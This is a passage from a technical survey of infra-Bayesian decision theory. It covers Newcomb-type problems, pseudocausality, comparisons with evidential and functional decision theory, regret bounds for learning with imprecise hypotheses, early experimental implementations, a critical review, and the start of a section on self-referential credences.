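If the agent pays when the predictor expected a refusal, the heads branch disappears, leaving the tails branch, where the agent gets nothing. Murphy does not benefit from the predictor's mistake, because half of 0.990 is less than 0.5. The infra-Bayesian agent therefore pays.

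The agent pays because of a prize it already knows it cannot win. As with the urn, this violates the principle that only outcomes that are still possible should matter. Following that principle costs $4,950 a game for anyone who expects to play, though this does not refute it.

Paying also doesn't commit the agent to giving $100 to every stranger who claims to have flipped a coin. Suppose its prior includes the hypothesis that the stranger is a fraud who asks for money after heads and never gives any after tails. Under that hypothesis, the policy of paying costs an average of $50 a game, whereas with a genuine predictor it gains an average of $4,950. The agent therefore pays only if the hypothesis that the predictor is genuine has more than 1% of the weight.

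### Transparent boxes and a prediction about the empty box

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, box A still contains $1,000, but the agent can see whether box B contains $1,000,000 before it chooses. A policy therefore has to specify what the agent does in each case. The policy π₁₂ is to take one box if box B is empty and two if it is full, and the names π₁₁, π₂₁ and π₂₂ follow the same pattern.

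Omega's rule can depend on what the agent would do on seeing box B full or on seeing it empty. Suppose first that Omega leaves box B empty if and only if it predicts that the agent would take both boxes on seeing B empty. Let the loss be 0 for $1,001,000, about 0.001 for $1,000,000 and 1 for $1,000.

| Policy | Result if Omega predicts correctly | Highest expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| π₁₁ | Box full, agent takes one: $1,000,000 | 0.001 |
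| π₁₂ | Box full, agent takes both: $1,001,000 | 0 |
| π₂₁ | Box empty, agent takes both: $1,000 | 1 |
| π₂₂ | Box empty, agent takes both: $1,000 | 1 |

The infra-Bayesian agent chooses the best policy, π₁₂. It would leave $1,000 behind if it saw an empty box, so it never sees one. If Murphy has Omega wrongly expect the agent to take both boxes when box B is empty, then box B is empty, the agent takes only that box, and all the weight disappears.

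A causal theorist takes both boxes whatever they see, because doing so adds $1,000, and therefore finds box B empty. If the predictor is perfect, no agent ever sees an empty box B and takes only that box, so the expected reward that evidential decision theory needs for that case is undefined. If Omega makes occasional mistakes, the expectation is defined, and the evidential theorist also takes both boxes, because the choice is no longer evidence about the contents once they are visible.

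### A prediction that the agent cannot disprove

Under a different rule, Omega puts $1,000,000 in box B if and only if it predicts that the agent would take one box on seeing box B full. The agent's behaviour on seeing a full box then determines whether it sees one. The best policies are π₁₁ and π₂₁, which both receive $1,000,000.

The loss is 0 for $1,000,000, 0.999 for $1,000 and 1 for nothing. A dash in the table means that the agent contradicts the prediction and all the weight disappears, so the expected loss is 0.

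| Agent's policy | Omega expected π₁₁ | Omega expected π₁₂ | Omega expected π₂₁ | Omega expected π₂₂ | Highest expected loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₁₁ | 0 | 1 | 0 | – | 1 | 0 |
| π₁₂ | – | 1 | – | – | 1 | 1 |
| π₂₁ | 0 | – | 0 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0 |
| π₂₂ | – | – | – | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The problem arises in the row for π₂₁. This agent would take only one box if it saw a full one, so a perfect predictor would fill the box. But Murphy can have Omega predict π₂₂ instead and leave the box empty. The agent then sees an empty box and takes both, exactly as π₂₂ would. Omega is wrong only about what the agent would do with a full box, which the agent never sees, so no weight disappears and the agent gets $1,000.

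Murphy can do this to every policy, so the agent expects an empty box whatever it does. It can guarantee itself at most the $1,000 in box A. Its two best policies, π₂₁ and π₂₂, are tied at 0.999. If it happens to choose π₂₁, the real Omega fills the box and it gets $1,000,000. If it chooses π₂₂, it gets $1,000 and has no reason for regret under its model.

Even an infinite reward in Nirvana would not help, because here the agent has no chance of reaching it.

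Omega is equally reliable under both rules, so perfect prediction alone does not cause the failure. Appel's explanation is that when the prediction is about the empty box, the agent accepts less in a bad situation to make that situation impossible. If Omega predicts wrongly, that situation arises and the agent can show the mistake. When the prediction is about the full box, the agent accepts less in a good situation to make it possible. A wrong prediction then keeps the agent out of the only situation where it could show the mistake.

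### Pseudocausality

Pseudocausality, as Gelb states it, is the condition that separates the two cases. A problem satisfies it if there is an optimal policy π* such that any policy π is also optimal when it takes the same actions π* would have taken in every history that π could produce when Omega predicts it correctly.

Let ν^π be the distribution over histories when the agent follows π and Omega predicts this correctly, and let C(π*) be the set of histories whose actions all agree with π*. The condition is that π is optimal if ν^π gives positive probability only to histories in C(π*).

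The full-box rule violates this. It has two optimal policies, and both fail the test:

- For π₁₁, the counterexample is π₁₂. An agent with π₁₂ always finds an empty box and takes only that box, as π₁₁ would have done, but it gets nothing.
- For π₂₁, the counterexample is π₂₂. An agent with π₂₂ always finds an empty box and takes both, as π₂₁ would have done, but it gets only $1,000.

XOR blackmail passes. The optimal policy is to refuse. The only alternative is to pay, which produces histories in which the agent receives the letter and pays, and these are inconsistent with a policy of refusing. Counterfactual mugging, the original Newcomb's problem and the empty-box rule pass in the same way.

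Gelb's theorem applies to an agent that faces the same problem over many episodes. By the theorem, if the problem satisfies pseudocausality, the lowest worst-case loss in the infra-Bayesian model converges to the lowest loss in the actual problem. Policies that become optimal in the model as the agent gives more and more weight to the distant future also become optimal in the actual problem.

In the proof, the agent follows π* in every episode, and Murphy has Omega expect some other policy π. If no weight disappears, every history that π can produce agrees with π*, so pseudocausality makes π optimal. The agent's loss is then the same as if Omega had predicted correctly. To do more harm, Murphy must choose a prediction that the agent has some chance of contradicting. An episode has finitely many policies, so each such prediction removes at least a fixed fraction of the weight. After many of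 them, almost no weight is left, and the loss that Murphy can add per episode shrinks to zero.

The second part of the theorem follows because Murphy can always let Omega predict correctly. A policy's worst-case loss in the model is therefore at least its true loss, so a policy that is nearly optimal in the model is also nearly optimal in the problem.

### The full box with an unreliable predictor

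A small change to the full-box rule restores pseudocausality. Suppose Omega still fills the box for every agent that would take one box on seeing it full, but also fills it 10% of the time for agents that would take both. An agent following π₂₂ now sometimes sees a full box and takes both boxes, which an agent following π₂₁ would not do, so π₂₂ is no longer a counterexample.

The new scale assigns a loss of 0 to $1,001,000 and a loss of 1 to $0. The loss is about 0.001 for $1,000,000 and 0.999 for $1,000. The true expected loss is 0.001 for π₂₁ and 0.9 × 0.999, or 0.899, for π₂₂.

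In a single episode, π₂₁ and π₂₂ still have the same expected loss. If the agent follows π₂₁ and Murphy has Omega expect π₂₂, the box is empty with weight 0.9, and the agent gets $1,000. With weight 0.1 the box is full and the agent takes one box, which contradicts Omega's expectation and removes that weight. The expected loss is therefore 0.899.

Two episodes are enough to break the tie. If Murphy makes the same mistake twice, a weight of only 0.9² = 0.81 remains, and the expected loss per episode for π₂₁ falls to 0.809. For π₂₂ the prediction is correct, no weight disappears, and the loss stays at 0.899.

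Over more episodes, Murphy does better to make only some wrong predictions. A contradiction removes the whole history, including the losses from earlier episodes, so each extra mistake reduces the value of all the others. After k mistakes in n episodes, the surviving weight is 0.9^k and the average loss in the surviving history is about k/n. The product is largest when k is 9 or 10, where it is about 3.5/n. Including the small loss from the other episodes gives these results:

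| Episodes | Worst-case loss per episode, π₂₁ | Worst-case loss per episode, π₂₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.899 | 0.899 |
| 2 | 0.809 | 0.899 |
| 10 | 0.348 | 0.899 |
| 100 | 0.035 | 0.899 |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.899 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.899 |

From about 9,000 episodes onwards, Murphy loses more than it gains from even one wrong prediction, and the worst-case loss for π₂₁ equals its true loss.

The number of episodes needed depends on how often Omega errs. If Omega fills the box for two-boxers only once in a thousand times, Murphy benefits from making up to about 1,000 wrong predictions, and its advantage with n episodes is about 368/n. The agent then needs about 3,700 episodes before the worst case for π₂₁ falls to about 0.1, compared with about 35 at the higher error rate. As the error rate approaches zero, the required number of episodes grows without limit.

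With an infinite reward for contradicting Omega, π₂₁ would guarantee $1,000,000 in a single episode at any error rate above zero. An agent with π₂₂ would expect $101,000 at the 10% error rate.

### Causal, pseudocausal and acausal belief functions

Appel and Kosoy apply a related condition to laws, which they also call belief functions. They distinguish three kinds of laws by how the agent's policy can affect what happens.

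In a causal belief function, the policy matters only through the actions the agent takes. Some set of environments that respond only to actions produces exactly the distributions that the belief function assigns to each policy.

In a pseudocausal belief function, the agent can also affect the world by making some histories contradictory. We can picture the hidden state as a destiny, which is a complete history of actions and observations. The agent receives the next observation in its destiny as long as it acts as the destiny specifies, and the destiny's weight disappears if it acts differently. A good policy contradicts the bad destinies. In this picture, a predictor can be wrong about the agent only if it gives the agent a sufficient chance to prove it wrong.

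The formal condition is simplest when Nirvana has infinite reward. If a distribution over histories is possible under one policy, it must also be possible under any policy that differs from the first only in situations that have probability zero under that distribution. What happens to the agent therefore cannot depend on what it would do in a situation that never arises.

An acausal belief function has no such restriction. The policy itself is part of the hidden state, so the environment can respond to any fact about it. The full-box rule with a perfect Omega needs this kind of belief function. An agent with π₂₂ is certain to find the box empty and takes both boxes. The policy π₂₁ differs from π₂₂ only in what it does with a full box, which an agent with π₂₂ has probability zero of seeing, yet Omega always fills the box for an agent with π₂₁.

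This condition is stricter than Gelb's because it covers every pair of policies, while hers requires only one optimal policy that passes the test. The empty-box rule shows the difference. If Omega wrongly expected π₁₁, an agent with π₂₁ would find a full box and take one box, so its actions would not reveal the mistake. That violates the stricter condition. But the mistake would earn the agent $1,000,000 instead of $1,000, so Murphy would not choose it, and the agent still finds the best policy.

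Even acausal belief functions must satisfy a continuity condition: what the policy does in the very distant future can make little difference now. In repeated Newcomb games, this allows Omega to fill the box if it predicts that the agent will one-box for the next hundred rounds. It rules out an Omega that fills the box only if the agent will one-box in every round forever, because two-boxing once, a billion rounds from now, would then change today's payoff.

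The kind of belief function matters because it determines how simple a model can be. Adding Nirvana turns any pseudocausal belief function into a causal one without changing the value of any policy, which is why the Nirvana trick works with ordinary environments. Turning an acausal belief function into a pseudocausal one can lose information, because it effectively lets predictors make mistakes that the agent may be unable to expose.

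Appel has worked out how much of a mistake is tolerable when Nirvana is worth 1. The size of a mistake is the largest change it makes to the probability of any event. If the agent's ordinary rewards never exceed some number x between 0 and 1, allowing mistakes does not alter the value of any policy, provided that the chance of the agent exposing the wrong prediction is always at least x times the size of the mistake.

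For example, suppose a judge predicts what an agent would do in a certain situation and uses the prediction to decide the agent's whole future. The situation arises 1% of the time, whatever the judge decides. The change in probabilities can be at most 1, so the condition holds with x = 0.01. The agent is then safe from mistakes if Nirvana is worth at least 100 times its best ordinary reward. But a more valuable Nirvana also makes the agent more willing to take an action merely because its hypothesis gave that action a low probability.

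For the perfect full-box predictor, no reward is enough, finite or infinite, and the modeller has to change something else. One option is to write the law out policy by policy, which gives the right answer but loses the simpler step-by-step model. Another is to make the agent's action occasionally differ from its intention and have Omega predict the intention, so that a mistaken Omega always has some chance of being exposed. A third is to extend the mathematics so that a contradiction can count as possible even when its probability is zero. Murphy then avoids the contradiction as it would avoid any other route to Nirvana.

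### Whether this is evidential decision theory in disguise

A reader of an introduction to infra-Bayesianism objected that the theory's treatment of Newcomb's problem looked like evidential decision theory with zero credence that Omega is wrong. The reply was that this is true for Newcomb's problem, where infra-Bayesian and evidential agents compare the same two results.

The objection does not hold for the theory as a whole. An evidential theorist refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging because they stop considering the tails branch once they see heads. They also pay the blackmailer, because they treat the letter as settled and ask what their payment would be evidence of. The infra-Bayesian agent pays in counterfactual mugging and refuses to pay the blackmailer.

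The objector could answer with a modified evidential theory, in which the agent chooses a whole policy before it observes anything and then keeps to it. This agent refuses to pay the blackmailer, because its expected loss is 0.01099 given a policy of paying and 0.01 given a policy of refusing. It pays in counterfactual mugging for the same kind of reason. It even gets the perfect full-box rule right, because the box is certainly full given a policy of taking one box on seeing it full.

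So the advantage over ordinary evidential decision theory in these problems comes from choosing policies in advance, which doesn't require maximin. Updateless decision theory already does this by recommending whichever policy looks best under the agent's original beliefs. Appel and Kosoy prove that when a single known environment depends on the agent's policy, an acausal belief function reproduces the updateless choice exactly. With a set of such environments, the agent chooses the policy with the best worst case across the set.

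Another reader asked why not combine ordinary Bayesian beliefs with updateless decision theory. That combination would work at least as well on the problems in this section. The case for infra-Bayesianism has to rest on realizability, because the Bayesian version needs a hypothesis that describes the predictor exactly.

### The comparison with functional decision theory

Functional decision theory treats an agent's decision as the output of a mathematical function, which an accurate predictor has in effect also computed. The agent chooses the output that would lead to the best result, given that the predictor's copy of the function would have the same output. The theory recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, refusing the blackmailer, paying in counterfactual mugging, and following the best policy for each version of the transparent boxes.

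Gelb describes infra-Bayesian decision theory as an approximation to functional decision theory, and the calculations support a limited version of this claim. The two theories agree in every problem here where the infra-Bayesian agent needs only one episode. They also come to agree over many episodes if Omega sometimes errs about the full box. If Omega is perfect, they never do, because the agent's model never favours π₂₁ over π₂₂. The approximation is therefore good for problems that satisfy pseudocausality, and Gelb's theorem does not extend it to other problems.

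She also sees an advantage in being able to define the infra-Bayesian version precisely enough to run as code in a learning agent. Functional decision theory requires the agent to consider what would follow if a function had a different output from its actual one, and there is no generally accepted way to calculate this. The infra-Bayesian agent only has to remove weight when its action and the prediction differ. But the models in this section have hidden states for every policy, so running them directly is practical only for small problems.

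The framework also assumes that the agent remembers everything it has seen and done. In 2020 Appel had not yet found a way to include the absent-minded driver problem, in which a driver must decide whether to turn off at a junction without knowing whether he has already passed an identical one.

Another limitation is that all of these comparisons give the agent a correct model of the predictor and then check what it chooses. Appel regards this as the easier part of the problem, and is more interested in whether an agent with a broad prior can learn from repeated play what kind of predictor it faces.

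## Learning when no hypothesis is complete: guarantees and experiments

An agent usually has to learn what kind of environment it faces by acting in it. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) define what such an agent can hope to achieve when its hypotheses describe the world only in part. In each of T rounds, the agent chooses an action, sees an observation and receives a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis M assigns each action a credal set of distributions over observations. The value of M is the highest lower expected reward that any action has under M.

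An environment satisfies M if, after every history and for every action, it draws the observation from some distribution in M's set for that action. It may use a different distribution each time, and its choice may depend on everything that has happened so far. The agent's infra-Bayesian regret on M is the largest value, over all environments that satisfy M, of

T × (value of M) − (expected total reward).

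A class of hypotheses is learnable if some algorithm keeps the regret after T rounds below a constant times T^p on every member, for some p below 1. The average regret per round then shrinks to zero as T grows. If p is 1/2, a hundred times as many rounds cuts the bound on average regret to a tenth.

Suppose an agent can pull one of two levers. One of its hypotheses is that lever 1 gives an expected reward of at least 0.5 in every round, and another is that lever 2 gives at least 0.6. If both are true, an agent with low regret under both must earn nearly 0.6 per round. If the agent also has the precise hypothesis that lever 2 gives 0.9, and it is also true, the agent must earn nearly 0.9. The true hypothesis that guarantees the most reward determines how much the agent must earn, so including more cautious hypotheses doesn't lower that amount.

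A partial hypothesis must still be true to guarantee anything. If lever 2's average reward is only 0.55 after some histories, the second hypothesis is false and gives the agent no guarantee. Infra-Bayesianism therefore weakens the realizability assumption but doesn't remove it. A designer could always include the hypothesis that anything may happen, which is certainly true, but it guarantees only the worst reward available.

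The definition also leaves out irreversible mistakes between rounds. M allows the same distributions after every history, so its value stays available in every round, whatever the agent has done. The definition excludes cases like Gelb's example of heaven and hell, in which one wrong move at the start removes the good outcome forever.

Research on learning against an adversary usually compares the agent with the best fixed action in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy instead use the value of M, because the usual standard can be too demanding. In some problems with many steps per episode, the unavoidable regret under that standard grows exponentially with episode length.

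### Optimism between hypotheses, pessimism within them

Kosoy proved bounds on this kind of regret in her 2024 master's thesis on imprecise bandits. A bandit is a learning problem in which the agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, and no state carries over between rounds. In an imprecise bandit, each arm has an unknown credal set of outcomes.

One of her examples is a doctor who sets the doses of several drugs each month for a patient with three possible symptoms. The chance of symptom A depends on the doses through a known formula with one unknown constant for this patient. The chance of symptom C depends similarly on the doses and on which other symptoms are present. Symptom B is hard to predict and may depend on the patient's whole history.

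A standard stochastic bandit assumes a fixed distribution for each arm, so it cannot represent symptom B. An adversarial bandit allows rewards to change arbitrarily from month to month, but with infinitely many possible doses, the theory requires the reward to vary with the dose in some regular way, which symptom B may not do. An imprecise hypothesis specifies the chances of A and C but not of B.

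Kosoy's algorithm works as follows:

1. Among the hypotheses it has not rejected, the agent takes the one with the highest value.
2. It pulls the best arm under that hypothesis until the average outcome is precise enough to narrow down the hypotheses substantially.
3. It rejects every hypothesis that does not fit the average within a margin of error, then returns to step 1.

The true hypothesis almost certainly survives these rejections, so the hypothesis the agent picks in step 1 has at least as high a value as the true one. As long as the average outcome fits the chosen hypothesis, the agent earns about that value or more and has no regret. If the outcome does not fit, the agent may lose reward, but it also gets evidence that eliminates hypotheses. Oesterheld and colleagues' agents test promised rewards in much the same way.

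Apart from logarithmic factors, the regret after N rounds is at most a constant times √N. The constant depends on the number of unknown parameters and on two geometric measures of the credal sets, but not on the number of arms. Kosoy proves that any bound of this form must depend on the geometric measures.

Regret grows only with the logarithm of N when there is a positive gap, which roughly means that mistakes that reduce reward are easy to detect. If a false hypothesis has at least as high a value as the true one and recommends an inferior arm, the outcomes that the two hypotheses allow for that arm must differ by at least a fixed distance. Pulling the arm therefore soon produces evidence against the false hypothesis.

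These bounds require each hypothesis to consist of equations about expected outcomes, such as "the expected number of leisure trips is 500". Hypotheses that consist of inequalities, such as "this arm pays at least 0.6", can be much harder to learn. Kosoy constructs a family of problems in D dimensions whose hypotheses approach inequalities. In the limit, the regret of any algorithm grows at least as fast as N^((D − 3)/(D − 1)). The exponent is 1/3 in 4 dimensions and 0.9 in 21, and it approaches 1 as D grows. If it reached 1, the average shortfall would never shrink.

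This happens because only outcomes on the wrong side of an inequality contradict it, so a bad round may rule out only hypotheses close to the arm the agent has just tried. The difficulty comes from having very many arms. With only a few, an agent can use ordinary methods for adversarial bandits.

### A prediction market and robust decision processes

Appel and Kosoy's 2025 framework allows any convex set. It separates estimating what the environment will do from choosing actions.

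The estimates come from an artificial prediction market with one bettor for each hypothesis. If a hypothesis is true but the market's odds lie outside its credal set, its bettor profits on average. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. No bettor can therefore keep profiting forever, so the market's errors relative to any true hypothesis must eventually become small. If each round's error is measured as a squared distance between distributions, the total error with 1,000 hypotheses stays below about 12.2 with 99% probability, however many rounds there are. This is close to what Bayesian updating achieves when one of its hypotheses is exactly true.

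Accuracy in this sense is not enough for good decisions. Suppose a true hypothesis gives an arm an expected reward of at least 0.7, the arm actually yields 0.8, and the market keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction is consistent with the hypothesis but too high. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor that profits whenever the market overestimates the reward.

The agent chooses actions by balancing reward against information. It looks for a probability distribution over actions that keeps regret low under every hypothesis that the resulting observations would barely distinguish from its current estimate. The decision-estimation coefficient measures how much regret even the best distribution risks, given a threshold for how small a difference counts as "barely". If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of the threshold, and the estimates are good enough,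 the class of hypotheses is learnable. If it shrinks more slowly than every positive power, no algorithm can learn the class.

Appel and Kosoy apply their method to robust Markov decision processes. In these, the current state and the agent's action determine a set of distributions over the next state and reward rather than a single one, and the agent plans for the worst case.

Robust planning is older than infra-Bayesianism, and Aryal and colleagues cite two papers on it from 2005. Most research on learning in robust processes assumes that each set consists of all distributions within some distance of a central one, and that the agent trains in a simulator that follows the central distributions. This approach needs an accurate simulator that the agent can model exactly. Appel and Kosoy's agent instead learns from the environment itself, without knowing the sets in advance.

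The rules of a robust process also usually do not depend on the agent's policy. In Appel and Kosoy's general framework, an "action" can be a whole policy for one episode, so a hypothesis can describe a predictor that responds to the policy. Neither of the paper's two applications includes such a predictor.

For a process with S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps, the new regret bound is H√(S³AT), ignoring constants and logarithms. The best earlier bound was H²(SAT²)^(1/3). The new bound grows more slowly with the number of episodes but much faster with the number of states. One factor of H in the earlier bound comes from scaling rewards differently. Without that factor, the new bound becomes smaller only after about S⁷A episodes, which is 40 million for ten states and four actions.

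Neither the thesis nor the 2025 paper provides an efficient algorithm. Appel and Kosoy leave open whether any polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret proportional to √T in robust processes. This is a serious gap for a theory that starts from the limits on an agent's computation, because a true and learnable hypothesis doesn't help an agent if learning it takes more computation than the agent has.

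### The first working agent

In May 2026, Aryal and colleagues presented what they describe as the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no lasting state. The program represents each infradistribution by the a-measures at its corners, and updating never increases their number. The agent calculates the lower expectation of each policy on a grid that includes randomized policies, then follows the policy with the highest value.

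Their first test compared this agent with a Bayesian agent on four two-armed bandits. Both agents had the same hypotheses and a uniform prior, and the infra-Bayesian agent's belief set had only one member. With the same random seeds, the two agents behaved identically. This checks that the program reduces to Bayes' rule when it should, but does not test imprecision.

In the second test, the agent's hypothesis specified only that arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities could change in every round, perhaps in response to the agent. Arm 2 guarantees an average reward of 0.4 and arm 1 only 0.3, so the agent always pulled arm 2. It would not switch even if arm 1 kept giving higher rewards, because its hypothesis allows arm 1 to become worse as soon as the agent switches to it.

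If the agent always pulls arm 2, it falls short of the better arm by at most 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 per round, while an agent that always pulls arm 1 can fall short by 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Aryal and colleagues report that always pulling arm 2 gives a lower worst-case regret than the classical agents have.

The comparison is weak because each of those Bayesian agents was certain of one corner of the allowed region, for example that arm 1 pays 0.7 and arm 2 pays 0.4. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the region would also have chosen arm 2. Arm 2's interval is arm 1's interval moved up by 0.1, so its lowest, middle and highest values are all higher.

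With other intervals, the two methods would choose different arms. Suppose arm 1 gives a reward between 0.3 and 0.9 and arm 2 between 0.4 and 0.6. Under a uniform prior, arm 1 is better because its average is 0.6 against 0.5. Under maximin, arm 2 is better because it guarantees 0.4 against 0.3. But arm 2 now has the higher worst-case regret, because it can fall short of arm 1 by 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, while arm 1 can fall short of arm 2 by only 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. Maximin therefore maximises the guaranteed reward but doesn't always minimise the worst-case regret against the better arm.

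### Newcomb's problem without anything to learn

The third test was Newcomb's problem with an imperfect predictor and smaller prizes: $1 in the transparent box, and $10 in the opaque box when it is full. The agent one-boxes with probability p. The predictor reads p and, if its accuracy is α, predicts one-boxing with probability

q = (2α − 1)p + (1 − α).

The opaque box is worth 10q on average, and the agent gets an extra dollar whenever it takes both boxes. Its expected reward is therefore

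10q + (1 − p) = (20α − 11)p + 11 − 10α.

If α is above 0.55, the reward rises with p and the agent should always one-box. Below 0.55, it should always two-box, and at exactly 0.55 every policy earns $5.50. With a perfect predictor, one-boxing earns $10 and two-boxing earns $1, while with a predictor that guesses at random they earn $5 and $6. With the traditional prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, the threshold would be 0.5005.

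The agent chose the best policy at each accuracy. But the program gave it the full table of payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and did not update its beliefs. Imprecision also made no difference to the calculation. Once the accuracy is known, each policy has a single distribution of outcomes, so its lowest expectation is just its expectation. An evidential decision theorist choosing among the same policies would make the same choices. The agent succeeds because it evaluates policies and knows how the predictor responds to them.

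Aryal and colleagues also report optimal behaviour in other known games, such as Death in Damascus, where a predictor tries to be in whichever city the agent chooses. Some of these games require a random policy, so they test the search over policies, but they don't test learning either.

A learning experiment could compare infra-Bayesian agents with learners that estimate the value of each action. According to Aryal and colleagues, Bell and co-authors showed in 2021 that these learners can settle only on ratifiable policies in such environments. Ratifiable policies still look best once the environment has adapted to them, but they need not be optimal. Nobody has yet shown an implemented infra-Bayesian agent doing better when it has to discover the predictor's rule itself.

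### The bandit with a trap

The fourth test does involve learning. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. The world is either safe or risky. In a risky world, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of a catastrophe that subtracts 1,000 from the reward.

The infra-Bayesian agent had ordinary probabilities for which arm gave more reward but Knightian uncertainty about whether the world was risky. The Bayesian agents gave the risky world a prior probability of either 99% or 1%. "Greedy" agents always took the action with the highest expected reward, while the others used Thompson sampling. Regret here is the expected loss compared with an agent that knows the true world.

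| True chance of a risky world | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th-percentile regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling, prior 99% | 7.5% | 28.8 | 124.8 |
| 99% | Thompson sampling, prior 1% | 64.5% | 595.2 | 950.4 |
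| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian, prior 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 1% | Thompson sampling, prior 1% | 1.5% | 1.6 | 6.8 |

These figures fit runs of 100 rounds with a 1% chance of catastrophe each time the agent pulls the trapped arm. Such a pull has an expected reward of 0.7 − 10 = −9.3, which is 9.6 less than the other arm's 0.3. The infra-Bayesian agent's median regret in risky worlds therefore equals the expected regret from one pull of the trapped arm. The median regret of the greedy Bayesian with the wrong prior equals that of about 63 pulls. At 1% per pull, half of all runs would have a catastrophe within 69 pulls, so the greedy Bayesian apparently keeps pulling the trapped arm until the first catastrophe and then stops.

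In a safe world, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to regret, so a regret of 39.6 means the infra-Bayesian agent made 99 such pulls in 100 rounds. It avoids the better arm because that arm might be trapped. But the worse arm behaves identically in safe and risky worlds, so pulling it gives the agent no evidence about which kind of world it is in. Its regret would keep growing by 0.4 per round however long the run lasted.

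The wrong prior led to large losses in risky worlds, but a moderate prior would have prevented them. If w is the probability of a risky world, the better-paying arm has an expected reward of 0.7 − 10w, which is below 0.3 whenever w is above 4%. A greedy Bayesian that started with even odds would therefore also have avoided that arm once it knew which arm it was.

The test also does not involve non-realizability, which is the theory's main motivation. The misinformed Bayesian had the true world among its hypotheses but gave it too little weight, so one catastrophe was enough to correct it. A test of non-realizability would need an environment that none of the Bayesian's hypotheses describes.

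One defence of infra-Bayesianism is that it assumes the worst only about what the agent cannot learn. In this bandit, the agent could learn whether the world was risky by trying the better-paying arm, so the modeller did not have to treat that question as Knightian. If "safe" and "risky" were separate hypotheses, the agent would have to try that arm to achieve low regret on both. Kosoy's rule for bandits would start from the safe hypothesis because it has the higher value, and would pull the trapped arm until the evidence counted against that hypothesis, so it would make the same early mistakes as the misinformed Bayesian.

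Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their regret bounds remain linear, meaning that the total loss can keep growing in proportion to the number of rounds. This is consistent with the theorems, which measure regret against the reward that the agent's hypothesis guarantees. In the interval test, the agent can lose 0.3 per round compared with the better arm, but it always earns at least the guaranteed 0.4, so its infra-Bayesian regret is never above zero. In the safe version of the trap bandit, the combined hypothesis guarantees only about 0.3 per round, and the agent meets that standard while earning less than half of what it could.

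### A critical review and what has changed since

In 2023, a mathematician who had studied infra-Bayesianism for more than three months under Kosoy's mentorship published a mostly critical review. The reviewer concluded that the theory improved on classical learning theory for non-realizable environments, though it was unclear by how much, and that it handled Newcomb-like problems well.

The reviewer's main complaint was the lack of concrete results. The theory had many definitions and some conjectures, but very few proven advantages over AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent. The reviewer also noted that basically only two people had worked on it for a few years, and advised newcomers to try their own approach before learning the formalism.

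In the discussion under the review, Kosoy cited the theory's guarantee for repeated games that satisfy pseudocausality. She acknowledged that the guarantee describes what a good agent should achieve and is not an algorithm. A simple algorithm could treat each policy as a bandit arm and learn by blind trial and error, but she thought this missed the point, which is to exploit regularities in the world. She cited her forthcoming work on bandits as evidence that better algorithms exist for some natural classes. Nobody had yet proposed an algorithm with a good regret bound for the models with hidden states that represent predictors, though she thought it very likely that one exists.

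The thesis and the 2025 paper address part of the complaint. They give explicit bounds for problems that neither stochastic nor adversarial bandits cover, and the general framework allows hypotheses about predictors. Neither provides the efficient algorithm for predictors that Kosoy expected.

The reviewer also objected that the theory does not deal with traps, which they considered the most serious shortcoming of AIXI as a model of a realistic agent. The later bounds do not change this, because they assume that every round offers the same guarantee. Another objection was that an agent general enough for the real world still needs a huge class of hypotheses, so it would learn very slowly and its prior might not be computable. In the 2025 paper, the bound on prediction errors grows only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, which limits the data needed but not the computation.

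The reviewer's broadest doubt was whether studying ideal agents helps us understand real ones. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* traces infra-Bayesianism to Kosoy's Learning-Theoretic Agenda, a research programme on the mathematics of learning agents. Its proponents hope that powerful AI systems will approximate some ideal, much as strong chess players approximate perfect play. Researchers could then prove results about the ideal and apply them to the systems. The reviewer expected real systems to be collections of rough heuristics, and doubted that a theory of optimal agents would have helped British generals predict Napoleon. Regret bounds cannot settle this disagreement, because they concern agents designed to satisfy them. Kosoy's plan includes building AI on better-understood principles, but the reviewer did not expect this to happen in time.

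Another participant objected to the theory's failure on the full-box rule with a perfect Omega. Kosoy was inclined to accept the failure. The best policy there specifies what to do after an observation that, under the agent's hypothesis, a two-boxing agent can never make. A learner that observes something its hypothesis rules out should reject that hypothesis and act on its others, so it has no reason to follow a plan that depended on the rejected one. Kosoy called following the plan anyway "too updateless". The critic still expected a good learning agent to solve such problems. Kosoy suspected that an impossibility theorem rules this out, but offered no proof.

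## Imprecise credences that come from self-reference

An infra-Bayesian agent has imprecise beliefs because its hypotheses don't fully specify the world. Campbell-Moore arrived at imprecise credences by considering self-reference. Suppose Alice will get a promotion only if her credence that she will get it is below 1/2. She may have no stable credence even if she knows everything else about her situation. Campbell-Moore's solution adapts the philosopher Saul Kripke's 1975 theory of truth.

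### Kripke's stages

The liar sentence λ is the sentence "λ is not true", so it is true if and only if it is not true. Kripke's theory builds up the notion of truth step by step and leaves sentences like λ undecided.

A reasoner starts without having decided whether any sentence is true. She can accept "0 = 0" and reject "0 = 1" immediately, because neither mentions truth. At the next stage she can accept "'0 = 0' is true", and so on. For compound sentences she can use the strong Kleene rules. She accepts "A or B" once she has accepted either part and rejects it once she has rejected both. Otherwise, the sentence stays undecided.

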